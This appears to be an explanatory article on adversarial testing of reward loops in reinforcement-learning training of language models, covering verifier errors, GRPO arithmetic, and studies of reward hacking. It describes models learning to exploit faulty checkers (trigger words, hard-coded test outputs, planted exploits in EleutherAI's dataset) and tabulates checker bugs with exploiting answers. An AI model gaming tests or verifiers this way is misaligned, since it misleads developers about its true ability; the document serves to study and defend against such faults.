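# Adversarial testing of reward and measurement pipelines in AI training

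## The parts of a reward loop and the ways each can fail

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now do much of their training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and an update to the model makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This cycle, repeated thousands of times, is called a reward loop. Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking the loop's parts (the tasks, the check, the records, and the arithmetic in between) to find faults before they affect training. It is needed because the update makes any high-scoring answer more likely, including a wrong one that scored well because of a bug in the check.

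### One task, from answer key to update

Take a small programming task. The prompt asks for a Python function, `second_largest`, that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. Behind the prompt, out of the model's view, sits an answer key of three unit tests, each pairing an input with the output that a right program must return:

- `[3, 1, 2]` should give 2
- `[10, 40, 20, 30]` should give 30
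- `[5, -5]` should give -5

A benchmark is a set of such tasks used to measure models. An environment is a task together with the files, tools and machinery the model works in.

Researchers call the model in training the policy. A language model writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt yields different programs on different tries. Each complete try is a rollout. Suppose the loop collects eight rollouts.

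The verifier then assigns the scores. A verifier can be a rule, a test suite, a trained model or a judge (a second language model that reads the output and gives a verdict). Here it is a short script that extracts the program from the model's reply, runs it on the three inputs, and returns 1 if all three results match the key and 0 otherwise. Suppose one of the eight rollouts passes.

The loop uses the eight scores to compute an advantage for each rollout, a signed number that determines how far to raise or lower that rollout's probability. The update then adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one become less likely, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Finally, the loop writes a log entry containing the rollout, its score and summary figures such as the average reward.

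Developers mostly rely on the summaries because there is too much other data to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the paper that made this style of training popular, drew 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total.

### How a score becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which an automatic check supplies the score, instead of a model trained to predict human preferences. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models that gave a reward of 10 for a correct maths answer or a correctly followed instruction and 0 for anything else. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for turning scores into advantages and updates. RLVR and GRPO can be used separately or together. *Tulu 3* ran RLVR with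 an older algorithm, PPO, which trains an extra network to predict rewards, *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a learned reward model, and DeepSeek-AI combined RLVR with GRPO.

GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts on the same task. For a group of G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its score minus the group mean m, divided by the group's standard deviation s:

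$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

In the example, one rollout scored 1 and seven scored 0, so the mean is 0.125. The passing rollout is 0.875 above the mean and each of the others is 0.125 below it. The squares of these distances add up to 0.875. The unbiased standard deviation is the square root of that sum divided by seven (one less than the group size), or about 0.354. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives the pass an advantage of about +2.47 and each failure about -0.35. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which standard deviation it uses; dividing the sum by eight instead of seven gives advantages of about +2.65 and -0.38.

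If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the task contributes no signal. Some systems skip the division, which has consequences of its own. By default, the training software of Prime Intellect, an AI company, only subtracts the group mean from each score, which would give +0.875 and -0.125 here.

Only the scores enter the formula. Whether they were deserved does not.

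### False positives, false negatives and wrong criteria

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, separate the reward that the designer intends, r\*, from the reward that the verifier emits, r̃. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier rewards, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. Their rates are conditional probabilities:

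$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

So ρ⁺ is a share of the wrong outputs only, and ρ⁻ a share of the right ones only.

The three tests above allow a false positive. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item passes all of them, but on `[4, 4, 1]` it returns 4, when the second-largest distinct value is 1. If it is the only one of the eight programs to pass, it gets the full +2.47. A false negative can occur when a program is correct but the script that extracts the code can't handle the reply's layout. The program then scores 0 and gets -0.35, so the update makes a correct program less likely.

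*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment on training with faulty test suites, describes a persistent false positive as "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task". Unlike a chance error, it rewards that program every time it turns up, and the harm depends largely on whether the policy can learn to produce it. A cruder program would skip the sorting and return the three expected outputs for the three test inputs. Any output that earns the reward without doing the intended task is a reward hack, regardless of motive.

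To count a verifier's false positives, a tester needs a stronger check to compare it against, called the reference check, such as a much larger test suite or a panel of judges. The reference check takes more resources to run and is usually fallible too.

A check can also fail either because it misapplies its criterion, which is a verifier error, or because it correctly applies the wrong criterion, which is a specification error. *TritonRL* (2025) gives a clear example of a specification error. Models that were supposed to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, passed the unit tests by calling ready-made library modules instead. The outputs were correct, but the tests didn't require the models to write the kernels themselves.

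Verifier errors and specification errors can be hard to tell apart with unit tests, because the test suite is often the only written statement of the criterion. The prompt for `second_largest` says "distinct", so the missing test for repeated numbers counts as a verifier error. If the prompt's author had meant "distinct" but left the word out, the same three tests would have been part of a specification error.

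Judge errors and rubric flaws need different repairs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in training on medical and science questions, where a judge scored each answer against a rubric, a weighted checklist of what a good answer contains. They tracked the checklist items that the judge had newly begun to credit. With a weak judge on the medical questions, the share of these items that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong judge therefore removed most of the judge error, but it did not fix the rubric's flaws. Even after training with the strong judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model's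 answers had improved mostly in completeness and had become less factually correct and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel as a stronger reference and not as the truth, which is the right way to read all of these figures.

### Reward hacking before RLVR

Researchers had described these failures years before 2024. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) has a section on reward hacking. It covers faults in the implementation, such as a buffer overflow (a memory bug) that an agent discovers in the code of its reward function. It also covers faults in the objective, such as rewarding a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, which leads it to close its eyes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) later formalized the idea. Roughly, a stand-in reward is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, over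 the set of all policies, no pair of reward functions has this property except in trivial cases.

RLVR seemed to offer a way to avoid reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI used rules instead of neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen neural reward models get hacked in large-scale training. Gupta and Joshi cite a paper on PRIME, another training method, that called exact matching of answers unhackable. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) made the strongest claim of the three, that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking". It argued that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

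That argument proves too little. Compiling `second_largest` shows that it is well-formed code, but not that it handles repeated numbers. Likewise, Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean, a widely used proof checker, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. DeepSeek-AI's position is easier to defend because the company claimed only that rules are harder to game than learned reward models, and Gupta and Joshi agree that this was a sound reason to choose rules.

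Two early papers also reported warning signs. *Tulu 3* found that average scores across its evaluations generally fell as training moved the model further from its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* observed that training algorithms do not account for errors in the reward signal, and that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of maths solutions, are incorrect.

### Six components to test

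Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter the loop: the reference answers, the answer extraction and verifier settings, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its surroundings. All four come before the advantage is computed. Errors can also occur after a correct score is produced, so a full test has to cover six components.

- Benchmarks and environments supply the tasks, and they mislead training when the answer key is wrong or when a rollout can reach the test files and rewrite them.
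- Verifiers turn an output into a score, and small coding decisions can bias them: in the example code that Ding, in *Reward Loop*, part of the manual for the training library verl, provides, an answer scores 0 whenever the judge's reply fails to parse as a whole number, however good the answer was.
- Logs are the developers' view of the run, and they mislead when they leave out the figure that matters, as a plot of reward alone would have done in the run that Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes, where reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.
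- The signal formula can put correct scores to bad use; dividing by the standard deviation, as Lambert notes, gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail.
- The sampling schedule decides which tasks and rollouts reach the update and which get a reference check, and a common filter that drops groups without a signal will drop a task that every rollout hacks along with one that every rollout solves.
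- The update procedure changes the parameters, and it can misapply a perfectly good advantage when the model that wrote the rollout differs from the model under update (Prime Intellect's software by default trains on tokens from a policy up to eight versions old).

Faults in different components can produce the same symptom. When the reward is stuck at zero, Verma recommends checking the spread of scores within the group, the answer-extraction code, and the reward for correct format. But the task may just as well be too hard for the model. This ambiguity is the main practical reason to test the parts separately before a run rather than diagnose them from the trained model afterwards.

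### What makes a test adversarial

An ordinary accuracy test estimates how often the verifier agrees with a reference check on typical outputs. An adversarial test searches for even one output, however strange, that earns reward it should not.

Training resembles a search for the verifier's errors more than an average over typical outputs. Suppose a verifier is 99.9% accurate on typical outputs, and the one in a thousand it misjudges is a wrong answer with a recognisable form, which it accepts. The first time that answer appears in a group with seven failures, it gets an advantage of +2.47, and answers like it will be a little more common in the next batch. The 99.9% figure applies only to the model's outputs before that update.

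The search can be short. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) ran a simple search that received only the verifier's reward, without access to its code. It found a rewarded wrong answer within two queries in 94 of 100 trials on maths and 98 of 100 on tool calls (structured commands to other software), and within four queries in every trial. Ray had deliberately put bugs in these verifiers and drew the answers from a fixed pool, so the figures measure how quickly a search exposes a bad verifier, not how many deployed verifiers are bad.

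Testers have borrowed most of their methods from software engineering. One is fuzzing, which means generating many deliberately awkward inputs to find ones that a program handles wrongly. For a verifier, the inputs are candidate answers, such as an empty reply, a reply with two contradictory final answers, or a program that never halts.

Mutation is one way to produce them. The tester takes an answer known to be right or wrong and makes a change with a known effect, such as flipping a sign or rewriting 1/2 as 0.5. The tester therefore knows what verdict a sound verifier should give for each new case.

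Differential testing runs two checkers on the same input and examines every case where they disagree. Ray pairs a loose checker with a strict one and treats any input that the loose checker accepts and the strict one rejects as a candidate exploit. The method cannot detect mistakes that both checkers share, so Ray claims zero false positives for the strict checkers only on the cases generated.

Testers can check their tests by planting a known flaw and seeing whether the search, or the training run, finds it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) injects known biases into judges to study how those biases set off reward hacking. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed a version for live systems, called trip wires. They suggested leaving a plausible vulnerability in place, monitoring it, and stopping the agent if it exploits it.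 They added that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it, while still exploiting something less obvious.

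## Which scoring errors a model can learn to exploit

Suppose two verifiers accept every right answer but also accept 1% of wrong ones. The first errs at random, so each wrong answer has a 1% chance of passing. The second accepts any answer that opens with the word "Certainly", and before training, 1% of the policy's answers, right and wrong alike, open that way. An ordinary accuracy test on the untrained policy's outputs would give both verifiers the same error rate.

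Suppose the policy initially solves 20% of its tasks. Under the random verifier, no feature of a wrong answer makes it more likely to pass, so only a rise in the share of right answers will reliably raise the score. Under the other verifier, an answer that opens with "Certainly" always scores 1, while any other answer scores 1 only a fifth of the time. The update therefore makes the word more common, which raises the false-positive rate. Once half the answers open with "Certainly", the verifier accepts half of the wrong ones. Once they all do, it accepts everything, so every advantage is zero and training stalls, whatever the policy's true success rate is at that point.

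### How random errors scale the signal

For random errors, a short calculation gives the damage. A right answer scores 1 unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its average score is 1 − ρ⁻, where ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate. A wrong answer scores 1 only when the verifier wrongly accepts it, so its average score is ρ⁺, the false-positive rate. The difference between the two averages is

$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

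Youden's index, J, is the average score of right answers minus the average score of wrong ones. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers average 0.9, wrong ones average 0.2, and J is 0.7. With a perfect verifier this gap is 1, so J is the factor by which random errors shrink it. Subtracting the group mean doesn't change the gap, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

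GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the scores on a task. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ. The same random errors shrink this gap more on hard tasks. With the J = 0.7 verifier, on a task where half the answers are wrong, the errors barely change σ, and the gap falls from 2 to 1.4, as J alone would suggest. On a task where nine in ten are wrong, the errors also increase σ, and the gap falls from 3.3 to 1.6.

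From this gap Rad and colleagues derive how the probability p of a wrong answer changes over training. In the simplest case, with learning rate η,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate" because noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong answers take over.

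To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems while randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
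| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The reversal at J = 0 is clear, although some models have improved on maths benchmarks even under purely random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning, and not the final result, has weaker support. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps with every noisy setting still below the clean one, and Rad and colleagues don't commit to a prediction of where longer runs would end. Many training recipes also add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. In their analysis, the policy then settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on J, so noise lowers the final result as well as the speed.

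In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives harmed training more than false negatives. The J/σ formula may explain this. On a task that the policy solves 13% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 with only the false negatives and 0.7 with only the false positives, because accepting 70% of wrong answers spreads the scores much more. Rad and colleagues instead link the result to how quickly wrong answers fade late in training, but their late-training rates favour the setting with only false positives.

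### When training can raise the error rate

The calculation of J assumes that all wrong answers to a task have the same chance of passing. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the chances differ. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on other features of the task or answer, such as a keyword or a format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The "Certainly" verifier has an exploitable error. A verifier that accepted any answer containing one particular 40-digit number would also have a systematic error, but a policy that never writes the number could not exploit it.

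Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because the answers can be checked exactly, which let them plant scoring errors and still measure true success. They trained two base models (models without instruction tuning), Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. A deliberately faulty checker supplied the reward, and an exact checker recorded how often the answers were correct.

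Qwen scored 20.6% before training and 85.6% after training with the exact checker. Random errors did Qwen little harm. It reached 82.2% when the checker randomly accepted half of all wrong answers, and 84.1% when the checker randomly rejected half of all right ones. But Qwen plateaued at 64.3% when the checker also accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and collapsed to 0.6% when the word was "python" instead. The same pattern of plateau and collapse appeared with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. Random errors did more harm to OLMo, which reached 93.5% with the exact checker but only 80.0% when the checker randomly rejected half of its right answers.

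J cannot explain the "python" collapse. The checker never rejected a right answer, so J could not fall below zero, and a J of zero predicts drift rather than a fall from 20.6% to 0.6%.

The explanation is the kind of answer that came with each word. With "Certainly", the Qwen and OLMo policies opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote Python-like code followed by a made-up output block containing an arbitrary number. Rewarding "python" therefore also rewarded a way of answering that was nearly always wrong.

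Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They score the model's outputs with the exact checker, compute the advantages A\*, and average them over the outputs that contain the trigger t:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,A^* \mid \text{output contains } t\,\right]$$

A positive value means that outputs containing the trigger tend to be better than the rest. They then ran 51 more training runs on OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these show the main patterns:

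| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True success after training | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Correct working that includes the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct working without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Correct working that includes the phrase |

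"Let me verify" was about as bad a sign as "reason step by", but it was less than half as common and did almost no damage. A plausible reason is that the policy learns to do addition while a rare phrase is still spreading, and once most ordinary answers pass, the phrase adds little reward. The experiment only covered phrases that initially appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, so it doesn't establish what would happen with a phrase that starts at 1%.

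Exploitation also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned an undeserved pass only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen's success rate fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. When it worked half the time, the policy did not exploit it and training went almost as well as with the exact checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage is calculated from the exact checker's scores, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty checker accepts the trigger. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer containing "python" earned only 0.5 on average when the trigger worked half the time, which was less than an ordinary attempt earned once the policy could solve over half the problems.

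The direction of an error can matter more than its rate. One faulty checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low, and training with it led to a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then changed the checker to accept near misses on one side only. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the results worse, especially for OLMo, probably because training now pushed the policy consistently towards overestimates or underestimates.

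Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, since training moves a policy away from whatever the verifier rejects. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. When they did this on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" trigger, that schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took an exact check every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker therefore gave every rollout the same score, and only the exact checker provided a training signal. Such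 frequent exact checks would be expensive if they required a panel of judges or a human expert.

### How much noise training can tolerate

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports on training Qwen3 8B with deliberately corrupted test results. The tasks came from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a benchmark of short programming exercises with about three tests each. The experimenters selected groups of rollouts at random, with a chosen probability, and flipped every test result in those groups. Average validation scores stayed within 1 point of the clean run up to a flip rate of 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The margins are wide. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and Plesner and colleagues claim no general threshold.

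The arithmetic makes this tolerance less surprising. Flipping all the scores in a group reverses the sign of every advantage but not its size. If the scores flip in a fraction q of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2q times the clean one. This factor equals J when both error rates are q. At a flip rate of 20%, the policy still gets 60% of the signal on average, in the right direction.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (Lv et al., 2025) found even more tolerance of reward noise in maths. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.85% without noise.

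By contrast, Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrupted the answer key instead of the verdict. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers produced by the model being trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier work had reported smaller losses from labels that were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the labels in that dataset had to be discarded, mostly because they were correct. They saw similar harm from mistakes already present in a dataset. In a sample of 600 database-query tasks from the BIRD benchmark, they corrected 62% of the entries, and models trained on the original version scored 5% to 12% lower than those trained on the corrected one.

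Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement between the two sides to the type of error, which explains much of it. Plesner and colleagues redraw their flips each time a task comes up, so no particular mistake earns reward consistently. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time, and if the reference came from the model's own errors, the model is already inclined to make that mistake. The difference shows up when J is calculated separately for each question. When the reference is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J is −ρ⁺, which is negative whenever the policy sometimes makes the matching mistake. If 10% of the references are wrong, training pushes in the wrong direction on those questions and in the right direction on the rest, which an average over all questions hides.

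The two noise rates also measure different things, so the papers' titles seem to disagree more than their results do. A flip rewards every wrong answer and penalizes every right one, while a wrong reference rewards only the answers that match it. Zhu and Kang's models scored a little over 3 points below the clean run on MATH-500 with half the references wrong, whereas Lv and colleagues' models learned nothing with half the rewards flipped. At a rate of 10%, both sides report modest losses.

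The distinction between random and systematic errors does not explain some results. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although a J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. The grouping of random errors also matters. With 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.891 when they flipped whole groups and 0.864 when they flipped individual rollouts, compared with 0.900 without noise. J is 0.8 in both cases, but individual flips scramble the ranking within a group. This comparison includes only two runs with individual flips.

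Plesner and colleagues also report a result that limits how broadly their paper's title should be read. When they replaced the unit tests with a small language model as judge, which predicted whether the code would pass, validation performance peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. With a larger judge, it reached 0.871. They don't identify what went wrong with the small judge, but an exploitable error would produce this pattern of rising reward and falling performance.

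### Leaky tests in a real benchmark

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, whereas *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested errors already in MBPP, whose few tests per task let many wrong programs through. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in two arms, each on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. The leaky arm rewarded programs that passed the original tests, while the other arm used the extra tests from MBPP+, an extended version with about 105 tests per task. The paper also used the extra tests to score both arms on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

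The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but its models scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks than those trained with the stricter tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The whole interval is below 1.5 points, the largest loss set in advance as negligible. Both arms improved on the starting model, so the small difference isn't the result of training failing in both.

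An audit of all 2,821 reported false positives, which were programs that the original tests rewarded but that failed the extra tests, found real bugs in only 47.57%. Most of the others failed because the extra tests or their inputs were faulty, or because the program followed a different convention or hit a resource limit. Treating every failure on the larger test suite as a real bug would therefore have greatly overstated how often the original tests rewarded buggy programs. Earlier versions of the audit put the share of real bugs at 68.84% and then 59.91%, and the final figure is still uncertain (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%) because the bugs cluster on a few tasks.

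The policy did not learn to exploit these false positives, even though they were systematic and persistent. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. They also did not become more common in further 800-step runs on two other models. Untrained models already produced most of the wrong outputs, and on the task that contributed the most persistent errors, no two of the 55 programs with confirmed bugs were the same.

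GRPO's comparison within groups helps explain this. If a group contains a correct program and a buggy one that both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor the bug. All the positive advantage goes to wrong code only when every passing program is a false positive, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass. It probably also matters how many problems reward the same behavior. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a word like "Certainly" earned reward on every problem, so updates from different problems reinforced the same habit. A missing test for repeated numbers rewards one kind of mistake on one task, and learning that mistake helps little elsewhere.

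The most useful result for testers is that an audit before training, which took little compute, predicted where false positives would occur. The audit sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. Across tasks, the rank correlation between this share and the share of false positives during training was 0.80. On tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all false positives.

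A bug that appears in 1% of the programs for a task has only about a 15% chance of appearing in a sample of sixteen. Training later revealed false positives on 74 tasks where the audit had found none.

The main results held up in two other model families, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. But all three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the tasks were short, and the experiment could easily have missed an average loss of less than 1.5 points. It is good evidence that a flawed test suite need not ruin a training run, but weak evidence about large models working on long tasks, because those models have more opportunities to find a scoring error they can exploit repeatedly.

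### How prior behaviour decides which triggers a model finds

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces, so the same faulty verifier can harm one model and not another. Egashira and colleagues repeated their arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as well as it did with the exact checker. With the checker that accepted near misses, the base models had plateaued, but this model tended to collapse at all but the strictest setting, probably because it could already produce nearly right answers and the checker gave little extra reward for exactly right ones.

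A model may also be able to exploit a verifier but rarely do it. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, describes a dataset built to elicit reward hacking so that researchers could study it. The dataset has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own vulnerable verifier, plus a secure verifier for comparison. Some exploits need only a particular string in a comment. In a harder one, the submitted program can alter the inputs from which the verifier computes the expected outputs. The problem descriptions also contain hints disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

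Reinforcement learning on these problems produced surprisingly little hacking. EleutherAI mainly used Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried different training settings, mixtures of exploits, and feedback from earlier attempts. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were real attempts at a solution with bugs that the vulnerable verifier had missed.

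The researchers then fine-tuned models directly on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded on about 35% of the unfamiliar types. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the verifier in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in under 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS used them much more readily. EleutherAI suggests this difference may be why Qwen was so slow to hack under reinforcement learning, though it had not yet run the matching experiment on GPT-OSS.

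Such habits may be easy to change. In *Countdown-Code*, a study by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) that Gupta and Joshi cite, six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer who finds that a policy never exploits a known fault therefore has to repeat the test after changing the model or fine-tuning it on new data.

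## Testing rule-based checkers and unit-test suites

A tester can look for faults in a checker before training begins, although whether a policy exploits them depends on the policy. Searching rule-based checkers and unit tests for faults takes little compute. Ray ran an entire fuzzing study in plain Python on a local machine, without a GPU.

### Fuzzing a checker

The study covers short maths answers, tool calls and small Python functions. It has five steps:

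1. Write seed tasks, each with a prompt and a correct answer, such as "What is 7 + 5?" and 12.
2. Mutate the answers in ways that fix the right verdict in advance. "Final answer: 24/2" is correct, while "Final answer: 12. Final answer: 13" is not.
3. Run a loose checker and a strict one on every mutated answer.
4. Save a record of each verdict, including the answer that the checker extracted and whether it could parse the reply.
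5. Compute the error rates from the saved records alone, and read the cases that the loose checker accepted and the strict one rejected.

The labels come from the mutations, not the strict checker, so they can expose a mistake that both checkers share. But Ray built the mutations, the bugs and the strict checkers around the same list of mistakes, so the strict checkers would be expected to reject every wrong answer, as they did.

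The list has eleven bugs, all easy mistakes for a programmer to make. The examples are invented and assume that the tasks are to add 7 and 5, book an event for Tuesday, and write `second_largest`.

| Task | Bug in the checker | Example of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Takes the first number anywhere in the reply | "12 looks tempting, but the final answer is 13" |
| Maths | Does not require a marked final answer | "I got as far as 12 and gave up" |
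| Maths | Ignores contradictory final answers | "Final answer: 12. Final answer: 13" |
| Maths | Tolerates near misses | "Final answer: 12.04" |
| Tool call | Checks only that the required fields exist | A call that books Friday |
| Tool call | Ignores extra fields | A correct call with an added field that invites the whole company |
| Tool call | Ignores duplicate fields | A call that gives the day as Friday and then as Tuesday, when the parser keeps only the last value |
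| Tool call | Extracts a call from the surrounding text | "Do not run this:" followed by a correct call |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests | A program that looks up the three expected outputs |
| Code | Accepts printed text as a result | A program that prints "2" and returns nothing |
| Code | Has no time limit | A program that never halts, which can hang the checker |

Over ten runs, the buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. Ray aimed the mutations at known bugs, so these rates don't measure how often a typical checker accepts wrong answers. They help explain why Ray's search rarely needed more than two queries, since each wrong answer had a good chance of being accepted.

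Ray then added the missing checks one at a time. In maths, requiring a marked final answer cut the false positives from 100 to 28 out of 120, rejecting contradictions removed none, and tightening the numerical tolerance removed the rest. The tool-call checker started with 437 false positives out of 500. The count fell to 374 after Ray added a check of the tool's name, 187 after checking the values, 124 after rejecting extra fields, 62 after rejecting duplicates, and zero after requiring the reply to contain only the call. For code, 55 of 100 wrong programs passed at first, 26 once printed text no longer counted, and none after Ray added hidden tests.

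These counts depend on the order of the fixes. The contradiction check removed nothing when it ran after the marker check, but it might have removed a good deal if it had run first, so this result is not a reason to leave out the contradiction check.

To see how the bugs would affect a reward loop, Ray trained a simple policy that only chose among fixed answer templates. With the buggy maths checker as the reward, the policy's average reward reached 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of its answers. With the strict checker as the reward, the average reward and the strict checker's acceptance rate were both 0.91. The experiment didn't use a language model, so it illustrates how a policy can learn to exploit the bugs but can't show how quickly a real policy would find them.

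### Checkers that never reach a verdict

Ray also ran some of the test cases through three existing open-source tools. One was math-verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face that compares maths answers. It accepted all 40 right answers and ten of the 60 wrong ones. All ten contained the correct value somewhere in the prose but had no marked final answer. Accepting them is a fault only if the task requires a marked answer, and Ray describes it as a mismatch with that stricter rule rather than a bug.

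A second maths checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, accepted all 40 right answers and no wrong ones. But it failed to parse 24 of the 100 replies, which must all have been wrong, since it accepted every right answer. It rejected these 24 for their format without comparing them with the answer key.

The third tool, jsonschema, checks whether structured data fits a template. It accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, a false-positive rate of zero, but it had also failed to parse any of them. A checker that crashed on every input or always returned 0 would get the same perfect score.

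Ray's remedy is to report coverage, the share of inputs that a checker can parse, alongside the error rates. Test sets also need to include correct answers. All the tool calls and programs in Ray's fuzzing runs were wrong, so those runs could not have exposed a checker that rejected everything.

### Maths checkers that reject equivalent answers

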